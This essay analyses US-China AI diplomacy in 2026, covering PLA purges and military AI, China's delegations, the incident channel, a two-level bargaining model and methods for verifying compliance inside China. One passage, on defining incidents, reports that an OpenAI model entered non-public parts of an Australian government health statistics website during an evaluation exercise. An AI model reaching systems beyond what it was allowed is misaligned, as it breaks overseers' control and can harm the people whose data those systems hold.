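Xi has removed so many senior officers that it is hard to say who below him could answer for a military promise. *Terminal Authority*, a 2025 China Brief assessment from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, counted at least 45 people the Party had purged from the PLA and the arms industry since 2023. They included 17 operational commanders, which is unusual because commanders have fewer opportunities for corruption than supply officers and political commissars. By mid-2025 the CMC had shrunk from seven members to four. In January 2026 the Defense Ministry announced that it was investigating two more members, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, which left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the head of military discipline, as the only active members.

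The purges probably make it easier to get the military's consent to an agreement. Few officers can object to a promise Xi wants to make, and those who remain have seen their colleagues purged. In 2025 China Brief found no visible sign that Xi's authority had declined. But he could also make a promise without hearing a frank opinion on whether the PLA could carry it out.

The purges would probably make it harder for the PLA to carry out limits on military AI. The CMC would have to define human involvement, write the definition into weapon designs and training, and check that units followed it. The purges have hit the parts of the PLA that this work depends on most. In 2023 Xi replaced the two top leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. The Party later expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had run weapons purchasing. China Brief also argues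 that the loss of Miao Hua, who oversaw political work in the PLA, has almost certainly made it harder for Xi to direct the PLA as an institution.

Xi may be trying to make the PLA more obedient, and new commanders who owe him their posts could carry out a clear order quickly. But frightened officers have good reason to hide problems, like the civilian officials whom Teets surveyed. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had found Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Some analysts doubt the story. If it is true, the leadership did not know the condition of some of its most important weapons. Software that selects targets without a human would be harder to detect than this kind of defect.

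Xi's distrust of his officers could affect military AI in two opposite ways. The Party insists on absolute control of its army, so it has a strong reason not to hand decisions to machines. That reluctance would make the Shenzhen understanding easier to keep. But the PLA's own media have complained for years that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand orders from above or make decisions in battle. Leaders who believe this may want software to do more of the commanders' work. An officer who is afraid to overrule that software would technically be involved in each decision but have little influence on it.

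## Who has negotiated with the United States on AI

Civilian officials have conducted nearly all of China's talks with the United States about AI. Beijing's choice of whom to send gives outsiders some evidence of which agencies have influence and what the leaders want from the talks. The evidence is imperfect because an agency can shape China's position without sending anyone.

### Whom China has sent

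The meetings in the table were between China and the United States alone, except for Bletchley and Paris, which were summits of many countries. Sheehan describes the first three delegations. The last column is interpretation.

| Meeting | Who represented China | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI scientist | Beijing saw AI safety mainly as a scientific subject |
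| Geneva, May 2024 | The Foreign Ministry's department for North America, with MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | AI was part of relations with the United States |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees MIIT | Beijing was more interested in the summit and in the industrial uses of AI |
| New York, September 2026 | He Lifeng, the vice premier for economic relations with the United States | AI had become part of the trade talks |
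| Washington and Shenzhen, September and November 2026 | Xi, accompanied by Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng | The leaders gave their consent, with the heads of cyberspace policy, diplomacy and trade present |

China's representatives have become more senior, from a vice minister in 2023 to vice premiers since 2025. This may be partly because of how other countries invited China. Sheehan writes that Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them to Bletchley at the last minute, whereas France invited them early and at the level of national leaders.

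The Geneva list included neither the armed forces nor the Ministry of State Security, which is probably the ministry that knows most about cyberattacks. Published lists can leave people out. The delegates could explain China's AI policy, but they probably had no authority to share what the ministry knew about cyberattacks.

### Why Geneva produced little

The American delegation in Geneva came from the National Security Council, the State Department and, Sheehan believes, the Commerce Department. The meeting produced no agreement, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

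American commentators mostly blame a mismatch between the delegations. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on AI chips. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, also says that China sent diplomats who complained about the controls, and he concludes that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. McGuire led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, so he knows the subject well, but he also has an interest in blaming the other side.

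The Chinese delegation was broader than these accounts imply. It included MOST, the CAC and MIIT, which all have experts on AI or work closely with them, though those agencies may have sent generalists or let the diplomats speak for them. It probably mattered more that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the delegation. That department manages relations with the United States, and chip controls were a major Chinese grievance in that relationship, so its officials would probably have raised the controls even if Beijing also cared about safety. The ministry has since given the job of coordinating AI policy to its arms control department, which Sheehan thinks would be a better choice to lead.

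The Geneva talks may have led to the November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits them with doing so in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each country already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so.

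### How AI became part of the trade talks

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software and would not be released publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart talks. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences, but none were Chinese, and it refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Beijing therefore had a practical reason to ask Washington about dangerous models.

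Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two countries would hold an intergovernmental dialogue, but the official Chinese announcement did not specify its scope.

It was unclear who would lead for China. Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, had reportedly helped Bessent arrange the dialogue, although the finance ministry has little to do with AI policy. By July there was a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, who chairs the commission above the CAC. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that such a senior politician would turn a technical exchange into a political one. But Cai could have spoken for the CAC, which tests Chinese models.

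Beijing chose He Lifeng instead. Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. On 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed a communication channel for AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Four days later, CCTV reported, China's Commerce Ministry said that He and Bessent had led a first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations, though the two countries had held AI talks before outside that arrangement. The same round also covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade deal.

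The ministry also said follow-up work would continue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement has some advantages because He and Bessent already deal with each other often, and He has close ties to the NDRC, which coordinates AI policy. But a quarrel over tariffs could delay talks on AI, and either government might offer a safety promise in return for a trade concession. CCTV named only the two leaders, so it is unclear whether anyone who tests AI models took part.

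### The September agreement

American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met, according to Kelly and colleagues. The economic officials had therefore probably agreed on the idea in New York, leaving the two presidents to approve it. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse of the technology, according to Xinhua.

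The two governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still used the term AI.

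China's public summary also left out the two subjects that Bessent wanted to discuss, EconoTimes noted. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing may have agreed to this privately, but an exchange on testing is so far only an American expectation.

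### Whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Apart from the disputed understanding on military AI, the results are unclear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. No official text of these guardrails is known, and the phrase may refer to the military understanding.

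It is also unclear whether the promised exchange took place in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced a date for the exchange. On 23 November the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, scheduled an online discussion titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). By early December there was still no public confirmation of the exchange and no list of attendees. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, so it is too early to say that they broke the promise.

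The trade part of the September agreement moved faster. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that a new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November and that its agriculture working group was due to meet soon. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results could build trust. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

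### Who would staff the incident channel

Neither government has said who would staff the channel on incidents. Each obvious candidate on the Chinese side has a weakness. The Foreign Ministry has the most experience sending urgent messages to Washington, but it has no direct access to AI laboratories. CNCERT, the cybersecurity centre under the CAC, would understand a technical report better, but might need permission from several superiors before telling Americans anything. He Lifeng's trade officials know their American counterparts, but few of them could judge whether a model had behaved dangerously.

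The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during a training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing about this, since the damage was small and the victim was in a third country. But Chinese officials could want to know, because a similar model might enter a Chinese website.

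A malfunction could also look like an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to an alert. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy raised the same danger before the May summit and recommended joint or parallel exercises. An exercise would at least force each government to decide who responds, and would show whether that person could reach a laboratory, a security agency and a senior leader quickly enough.

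### Officials with power and officials with contacts

Before Beijing chose He Lifeng, Sheehan had suggested which Chinese bodies the United States should talk to about each subject:

- mandatory testing of frontier models: the CAC and the organisations under it
- AI policy as a whole: the NDRC
- the scientific future of AI and its long-term effects: MOST
- industrial uses and their standards: MIIT
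- international rules: the Foreign Ministry and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission

He thought that Bessent's most logical counterpart was He Lifeng, and that the NDRC or the Foreign Ministry's arms control department could lead the delegation. The CAC might lead a working group on testing.

Sheehan also observed that the officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. The CAC, for example, is powerful, and in the early 2010s it had many contacts with American technology companies that hoped to enter the Chinese market. But as far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience with foreign officials on technical or regulatory questions. MOST, by contrast, has taken part in AI diplomacy but now has only an indirect role in regulating AI.

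He Lifeng partly solves this problem, because he has high rank and regular contact with Washington. But his experience with Americans is in trade, and he supervises neither the CAC nor the Ministry of State Security. He could promise that China would discuss testing, but he would need other leaders' help to make either body share anything.

Sheehan acknowledges that he has never been an American diplomat or arranged government talks, and that Beijing will choose its own delegates. He also expects each country's domestic rules to matter more than any agreement between the two countries. If he is right, choosing the wrong counterpart would do little harm as long as useful information about testing reached the CAC. It would do more harm in negotiations over a binding commitment, because a delegation without the regulator might accept a test that the regulator could not run.

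### Pressure or a modest exchange

American specialists also disagree about what the talks should try to achieve. McGuire wants a dialogue limited to safety, combined with "maximum pressure" through stricter chip controls. Before the May summit, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. He argues that closing the gaps in the controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on Chinese AI in exchange for modest limits on American models, and that they would comply because superior American AI could help catch them cheating.

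China's record partly supports this argument, because Beijing wrote nuclear export rules and tightened fentanyl controls under American pressure. But in the nuclear case, the United States also offered cooperation that China wanted. McGuire would offer limits on American models but no chips.

McGuire himself writes that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. If the United States widened its lead and then proposed limits, those strategists would have more reason to suspect a trap. Pressure might also affect Chinese agencies differently. The NDRC might want a deal that eased a chip shortage, but security officials could use the shortage as an argument for keeping foreigners away from Chinese models. Chip controls may have less effect than McGuire expects. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of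 the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, but he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose something much less ambitious. Technical experts would meet regularly to explain how they test models and reduce risks, without either government giving anything up in return. They would begin with a few risks, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage power grids or other critical systems. They could also discuss how to secure open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The talks would not cover chip controls, Chinese access to American models, or American pressure on China to restrict its open-source models.

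This would need little from the Chinese bureaucracy beyond consent and a few knowledgeable delegates, so it could continue despite disputes between agencies. It would also be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because neither country would have to do anything it did not already want to. But better testing methods could reduce risk if the CAC adopted them for its own reasons. Singer also favours talks on testing. He notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks, so Chinese experts have more to contribute than they did in 2024.

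The two proposals overlap. McGuire accepts a narrow dialogue, MacCarthy and Schonander do not ask Washington to relax its chip controls, and both proposals would keep those controls out of the safety talks. The governments have made that harder by putting AI in the trade consultations, where Chinese officials can raise chips at any time. But the incident channel goes beyond what MacCarthy and Schonander recommended in July, when they thought a formal crisis mechanism was too much to hope for.

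### A two-level game

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game played on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other, but each must also win approval at home. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that could win approval in a given country. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. Approval need not involve a vote, because an agency that has to carry out an agreement can defeat it by refusing to act.

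Suppose China and the United States are negotiating over how much information about AI testing China will share, on a scale from 0 to 10. At 0, China shares nothing. At 2, it names the dangers it tests for, at 4, it explains its methods and gives some results, and at 10, it shares everything, including secret attack techniques. All the numbers are invented.

The Foreign Ministry would accept any level of openness from 2 to 8. Its minimum is 2 because it wants an agreement that looks worthwhile. The CAC would accept 1 to 5, because more openness than that might expose how it controls political content. The Ministry of State Security would accept 0 to 3, to protect what it knows about attack methods. Washington needs at least 4.

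The range that all three Chinese bodies would accept runs from 2, the highest of their minimums, to 3, the lowest of their maximums. The table shows how this range changes depending on who has a veto.

| Bodies with a veto in China | What China could accept | Possible deals with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry, CAC and State Security | 2 to 3 | None |
| Foreign Ministry and CAC | 2 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
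| Foreign Ministry only | 2 to 8 | 4 to 8 |

A deal is therefore possible only if State Security has no veto or the leaders overrule it. The Foreign Ministry and the CAC would both accept a deal at 4, but their agreement is not enough. If the Foreign Ministry could also ignore the CAC, it might sign a deal at 7. But the CAC would have to supply much of the information, and it could deliver less than the diplomats had promised.

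State Security could do the same after the leaders had overruled it. It might send outdated methods or classify the useful ones, so that the Americans received a 3 after China had promised a 4. They could not tell from the 3 alone whether China's leaders had approved this.

Negotiators could also limit the deal to tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons, and leave out cyberattacks. State Security might then accept as much as 5, so a deal at 4 or 5 would be possible without overruling anyone. But it would not cover the danger that led to the 2026 talks.

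Domestic opposition can also help a negotiator. Even if State Security had no veto, Chinese diplomats could claim that it would block anything above 4, and get a deal at 4 when they could have accepted 5. Washington would struggle to tell whether the claim was true. A delegation that included State Security officials would be some evidence that the ministry's consent mattered, but Beijing could also send them to make the claim more believable.

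Foreign pressure can change what domestic groups accept. Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where governments promised measures that some of their own officials already wanted, and the foreign demands helped those officials win at home. China's AI safety experts used a similar opportunity when they argued that the country needed an institute in order to join an international network. An American request for shared tests might help the same experts, as long as their opponents could not present it as an attempt to control Chinese AI.

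The real agencies' limits are unknown and could not be measured on a single scale. State Security might care a great deal about one attack method and very little about a hundred other test results. Xi may also be able to overrule any of the three bodies easily. If so, the deal would depend mainly on whether he thought it was worth his attention.

### Divisions in Washington

The phrase "Washington needs at least 4" hides similar disagreements within the US government. Bessent leads the talks for the Treasury, but the Commerce Department runs chip controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent had disagreed publicly with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about such restrictions, but after the summit he said that everyone was following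 Trump's instructions. Chinese officials would have had to guess whether the timing was a coordinated signal or the result of one department pursuing its own policy.

Trump has not been consistent either. In September he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Members of Congress from both parties could limit what a president offers. MacCarthy and Schonander note that some already want to write tougher chip controls into law. The administration can hold a dialogue without Congress's approval, but a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

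The invented example also assumes that only China has to share information. Chinese experts want the exchange to be mutual. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that China would not accept a framework for assessing risks that the United States had defined alone. If each country had to share as much as it received, the Treasury might accept 2 to 6, but American intelligence agencies might accept only 0 to 3, for the same reasons as their Chinese counterparts. If those agencies had a veto, Washington would demand at least 4 but offer no more than 3, so no deal would be possible even if Xi overruled the Ministry of State Security.

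American developers would have a say too, because they know their models best. Singer wants the government to work closely with them so that talks do not reveal trade or security secrets. He would also exclude some subjects, such as how testers get models to disclose sensitive data. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and a month later it still limited the more capable one, Mythos 5, to approved American users. It would probably be reluctant to give China detailed results from testing a model it restricts so tightly.

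## Whether compliance inside China could be verified

Neither China nor the United States has tried any method of checking whether the other is keeping an AI agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the official texts on the dialogue and incident channel, which mention no checks. Researchers have so far produced only designs and thought experiments, most of which treat China as a single party.

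*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a government declares how its developers use AI chips and a foreign verifier checks whether the declarations are true and complete. In China, a declaration could be false even if Beijing believed it, because a city or company might have misled the ministry that wrote it. The verifier would then have to find out who was responsible as well as what had happened.

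### How one treaty plan could fail in China

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would pause development of the most powerful AI for 20 years. National regulators would license large models and could stop training runs, dissolve companies and prosecute individuals. The plan expects these regulators to be largely independent of politics. A 2025 critique examined how the plan's first phase would work given Chinese political incentives and described four ways it could fail.

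The regulator might give way to pressure from leaders, cities or companies. It could at first overlook an underreported training run, and later be unaware of a dangerous project or complicit in it. The critique expresses doubt that China could have a truly independent regulator, so it recommends aiming for competence and openness, as in civil nuclear power. In that sector, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work alongside two Chinese nuclear authorities. But China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the IAEA inspects only civilian facilities that China has offered. An AI agreement on the same terms would let Beijing keep any site closed to inspectors.

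A city might also protect a laboratory that brought it growth and prestige, by delaying inspections or filtering the information that reached regulators. The critique compares this with Hebei and Shandong, where local governments underreported pollution until Beijing sent its own inspectors. It therefore favours central inspection, along with foreign equipment and training that would let an international body observe local officials without openly accusing them. But Zhao and Yuan's study of hidden discharges suggests that central inspectors might have to stay permanently, and Chinese officials would probably guess that the foreign training was a way to observe them.

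Companies could take advantage of the plan's use of computing power as a measure of danger. Some Chinese models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, came close to matching much larger Western ones with far less computing power for training. The critique argues that evasion is especially likely in China because competition is fierce and legal liability is weak, but its main example is a single retailer, Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data. It proposes better technical records and a role for the Party committees inside companies. Those committees would need technical staff, and they answer to the same Party that wants AI companies to grow.

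Finally, Beijing itself could decide to leave an agreement. It will have less to lose by doing so once China can make enough advanced chips. The critique recommends sanctions for leaving and rewards for staying, including access to advanced chips with built-in controls. Those chips would add to the computing power that the agreement was meant to limit, so the controls would have to be very reliable.

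Some of these remedies conflict. If Beijing had more control over cities and companies, it could prevent more local evasion, but it could also more easily run a secret project of its own. The critique does not estimate how likely any of the failures is. It says the United States and the leading AI laboratories may currently be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China.

### What the methods would require of China

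Three Chinese laws would complicate almost any check that needed Chinese cooperation. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, forbids unauthorised disclosure of classified information. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase that officials can interpret broadly. Beijing could make exceptions to all three, but the Ministry of State Security would probably want a say in the decision.

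China has published no procedure for AI inspections, so the choice of bodies in the table is an inference from their present powers.

| Method | What it could show | Chinese bodies that would have to agree | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who owns AI chips, and how many | Ministry of Commerce, customs, MIIT | Data Security Law |
| Data-centre inspection | Which chips are at a site | NDRC, MIIT and the host city, or the Central Military Commission for military sites | State Secrets Law, Counter-Espionage Law |
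| Hardware checks | Where chips are, and perhaps what they are doing | CAC, MIIT, chipmakers such as Huawei | Data Security Law, State Secrets Law |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | None | None |
| Electricity records | Sites with heavy, constant power use | National Energy Administration, grid companies | Data Security Law |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know about undeclared work | Ministry of State Security, CAC, employers | Counter-Espionage Law, State Secrets Law |

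**Chip records.** Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners.

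Beijing could fill this gap by combining customs records with sales records from Chinese chipmakers. But some Chinese companies have chips obtained in breach of American export controls, and would be reluctant to declare them unless Washington promised not to use the declarations as evidence. Even complete records would show only where the chips were supposed to be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as low in effectiveness.

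**Data-centre inspection.** Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras without waiting for new technology. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but invasive. Visits can still fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with a chip-smuggling scheme that allegedly included deceiving inspectors.

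Video inspections would be cheaper and less intrusive, but also less reliable. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an inspector could instead ask an owner to send in a few randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. This would cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 chips found that about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. They propose delivering the chips to an American embassy or consulate. Beijing would be unlikely to accept this, so an agreement with China would need a neutral place.

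China admits international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology houses the office that carries out the treaty there. Since 2004, the Ministry of Commerce has also arranged visits by American officials to check on goods exported to China. Either ministry could therefore host AI inspections, although neither could order the armed forces to open a site.

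Inspectors would also need a way to reach sites that China had not declared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows the chemical weapons treaty's "challenge inspections", which a member can request at a site it suspects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge the host country has agreed to. A warrant could help Beijing overrule reluctant city officials, because they would be defying an obligation that China's leaders had already accepted.

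A chip can help prove its location by answering signals from servers at known places. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A single measurement could show that a chip was not on another continent, but not which building it was in. This makes the method more useful for enforcing export controls than for verifying limits on activity inside China. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

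The main obstacle would be Chinese suspicion. In July 2025 the CAC summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing. Chinese officials would probably accept only devices that their own experts had examined. Huawei would also have to add similar features to its chips.

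Other devices could monitor what chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one that would record traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, for later checks that both sides could trust. Baker and colleagues discuss sensors and network devices that could work with existing chips, but precise checks might require millions of these devices.

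Most of this technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware methods and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also concludes that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. Joint research might make the devices more acceptable in China, because Chinese engineers would know how they worked.

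**Monitoring from outside.** Satellites can look for data centres without China's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images can reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Detection becomes much less reliable below that size. The figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or serving an ordinary chatbot.

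The draft treaty would forbid each country from interfering with the other's satellites, using language from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Intelligence agencies could also look for payments, messages or hiring that pointed to a secret project. Finding such a project would be harder than finding the source of CFC-11, because a data centre does not release a distinctive gas that foreign stations can measure.

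**Interviews and whistleblowers** are among the methods that governments could adopt soonest, according to Baker and colleagues. Large AI projects involve many people who might notice a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to an early version of Gemini. Employees could make regular short visits to an office that the verifier controlled, so that a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. The two governments could agree on the interview questions in advance to protect trade secrets.

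In China, an employee who answered those questions might be accused of spying. Beijing would have to exempt the interviews from the secrecy laws, and employees would have to believe that the Ministry of State Security would respect the exemption. That would probably take a lot of trust, given that some DeepSeek employees are reportedly restricted from traveling. Interviews may also become less useful as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a project is doing.

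### Working out who broke the agreement

Suppose satellite images show a large data centre that China has not declared. The leadership may be cheating, a city or company may be evading the rules without Beijing's knowledge, or there may be an innocent explanation, such as a clerical error. This example uses invented probabilities to show the reasoning.

Before seeing the images, a foreign government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the leadership is cheating, a 30 percent chance of local evasion and a 65 percent chance of no violation. It expects the images to look suspicious 80 percent of the time if the leadership is cheating, 50 percent of the time if there is local evasion, and 2 percent of the time if there is no violation. It then asks Beijing to open the site. The leadership would open it quickly 20 percent of the time if it was cheating, 70 percent of the time if it did not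 know about local evasion, and 90 percent of the time if there was no violation.

The table applies these chances to 10,000 imaginary cases.

| | Leadership cheating | Local evasion | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 500 | 3,000 | 6,500 | 10,000 |
| Suspicious finding | 400 | 1,500 | 130 | 2,030 |
| Finding, and Beijing opens the site quickly | 80 | 1,050 | 117 | 1,247 |
| Finding, and Beijing does not open it quickly | 320 | 450 | 13 | 783 |

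The leadership is cheating in 400 of the 2,030 cases with a suspicious finding, or about 20 percent. Local evasion accounts for about 74 percent. A suspicious finding is therefore strong evidence of a violation but much weaker evidence that Beijing ordered it.

If Beijing opens the site quickly, the chance that the leadership is cheating falls to about 6 percent, and the chance of local evasion rises to 84 percent. If Beijing does not open it quickly, the chance that the leadership is cheating rises to 41 percent. Local evasion is still more likely, at 57 percent, so a government that treated every delay as proof of cheating by the leadership would be wrong more often than not.

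The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. A more suspicious government might begin with a 20 percent chance of central cheating, 30 percent of local evasion and 50 percent of neither. The same finding would raise its estimate of central cheating to 50 percent, and quick access would then lower it only to 22 percent. American officials with different views of China could therefore recommend opposite responses to the same evidence.

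Quick access would also be weaker evidence that the leadership was complying if Beijing knew how much weight foreigners gave it. If a cheating leadership granted quick access 70 percent of the time, the chance of central cheating would still be about 19 percent after access was granted. What inspectors found inside would then matter much more than how fast they got in.

Beijing might also know about local evasion and tolerate it. China's tobacco policy suggests that this could be common when enforcement is expensive. A single finding could not show whether Beijing tolerated a violation or didn't know about it, but repeated violations after Beijing had received clear warnings would suggest tolerance.

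Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence could first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both countries. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the verifier could examine the suspicious site more closely, ask for more intrusive checks or, in an emergency, demand that the chips be switched off during the investigation. This gradual approach suits a divided state because it gives Beijing time to find out what its own officials have done. It works less well against a fast-moving danger, because a developer could finish training a model while the experts were still seeking clarification.

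### Whether divisions help or hurt outsiders

A fragmented state may be easier to observe from outside. An undeclared data centre would need land from a city, electricity from a grid company, chips from a supplier and people to build and run it. Each would learn something about the project, and some might have reasons to disclose it. A developer that obeyed a training limit would lose customers to a rival that broke it, so it might report the rival. City governments also like to advertise their AI projects, as Beijing's did with its model registrations. Outsiders could compare these announcements with the national declaration.

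On the other hand, outsiders depend on Beijing for much of the information they would check, and Beijing may be badly informed, as it was early in the Wuhan outbreak. If something similar happened with AI, the Foreign Ministry could confidently deny a violation that a city government already knew about. Inspectors could also lose weeks while agencies argued about which of them could let the inspectors in. Rivals who report violations may also exaggerate or lie, so more leaks would bring more false alarms.

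Foreign checks could help Beijing learn what is happening inside China. Automated pollution monitors gave it readings that local officials could no longer edit, and data from AI chips could also bypass local officials if it went to Beijing and the foreign partner at the same time. Leaders who distrusted local reports might see some value in this. Security officials would still object to giving foreigners the data, and Beijing could collect it without foreign involvement.

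Fragmentation probably makes a violation easier to detect but harder to attribute and stop. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A city that hid a commercial data centre would have to involve many ordinary employees and contractors. Fragmentation helps least in the most worrying case, a secret project under the leadership or the armed forces, which could rely on a smaller, carefully chosen group. An absence of leaks would therefore be better evidence against widespread local evasion than against central cheating.

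Under Xi, journalists and officials also have more reason to keep quiet. Divisions within the state could therefore still cause China to carry out an agreement badly, with few leaks reaching outsiders.

### Designs for a divided state

An agreement that depended on fewer people would be easier to check, but only if the verifier could see what those people did. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Who in China would have to comply | What a foreign partner would need to check |
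|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of models from named developers | A few developers and the CAC | That the tests are genuine and cover the model actually in use |
| Cap on chip ownership | All large owners of AI chips | That no large group of chips is undeclared |
| Limit on training | Chip owners, data-centre operators and developers | The same, plus what the declared chips are doing |
| Human control of military AI | The Central Military Commission and the armed forces | Orders, software and conduct in battle, nearly all of them secret |

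The military pledge involves a single chain of command, but it would be the hardest to verify. Satellites cannot show whether an officer chose a target or merely approved a computer's choice. An American government that accepted such a pledge would mostly have to rely on Xi's interest in keeping it.

Joint testing looks more promising. The agreement could name the developers, and the CAC already has access to their models before public launch through its registration system. Scher and Thiergart identify three problems the partners would still have to solve: confirming that they are testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that measure the danger properly. Chips that can run a program in a protected area neither side can read might help with secrecy, but current versions may not withstand a determined government. The list of developers would also miss new ones,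 so the two governments would have to update it often.

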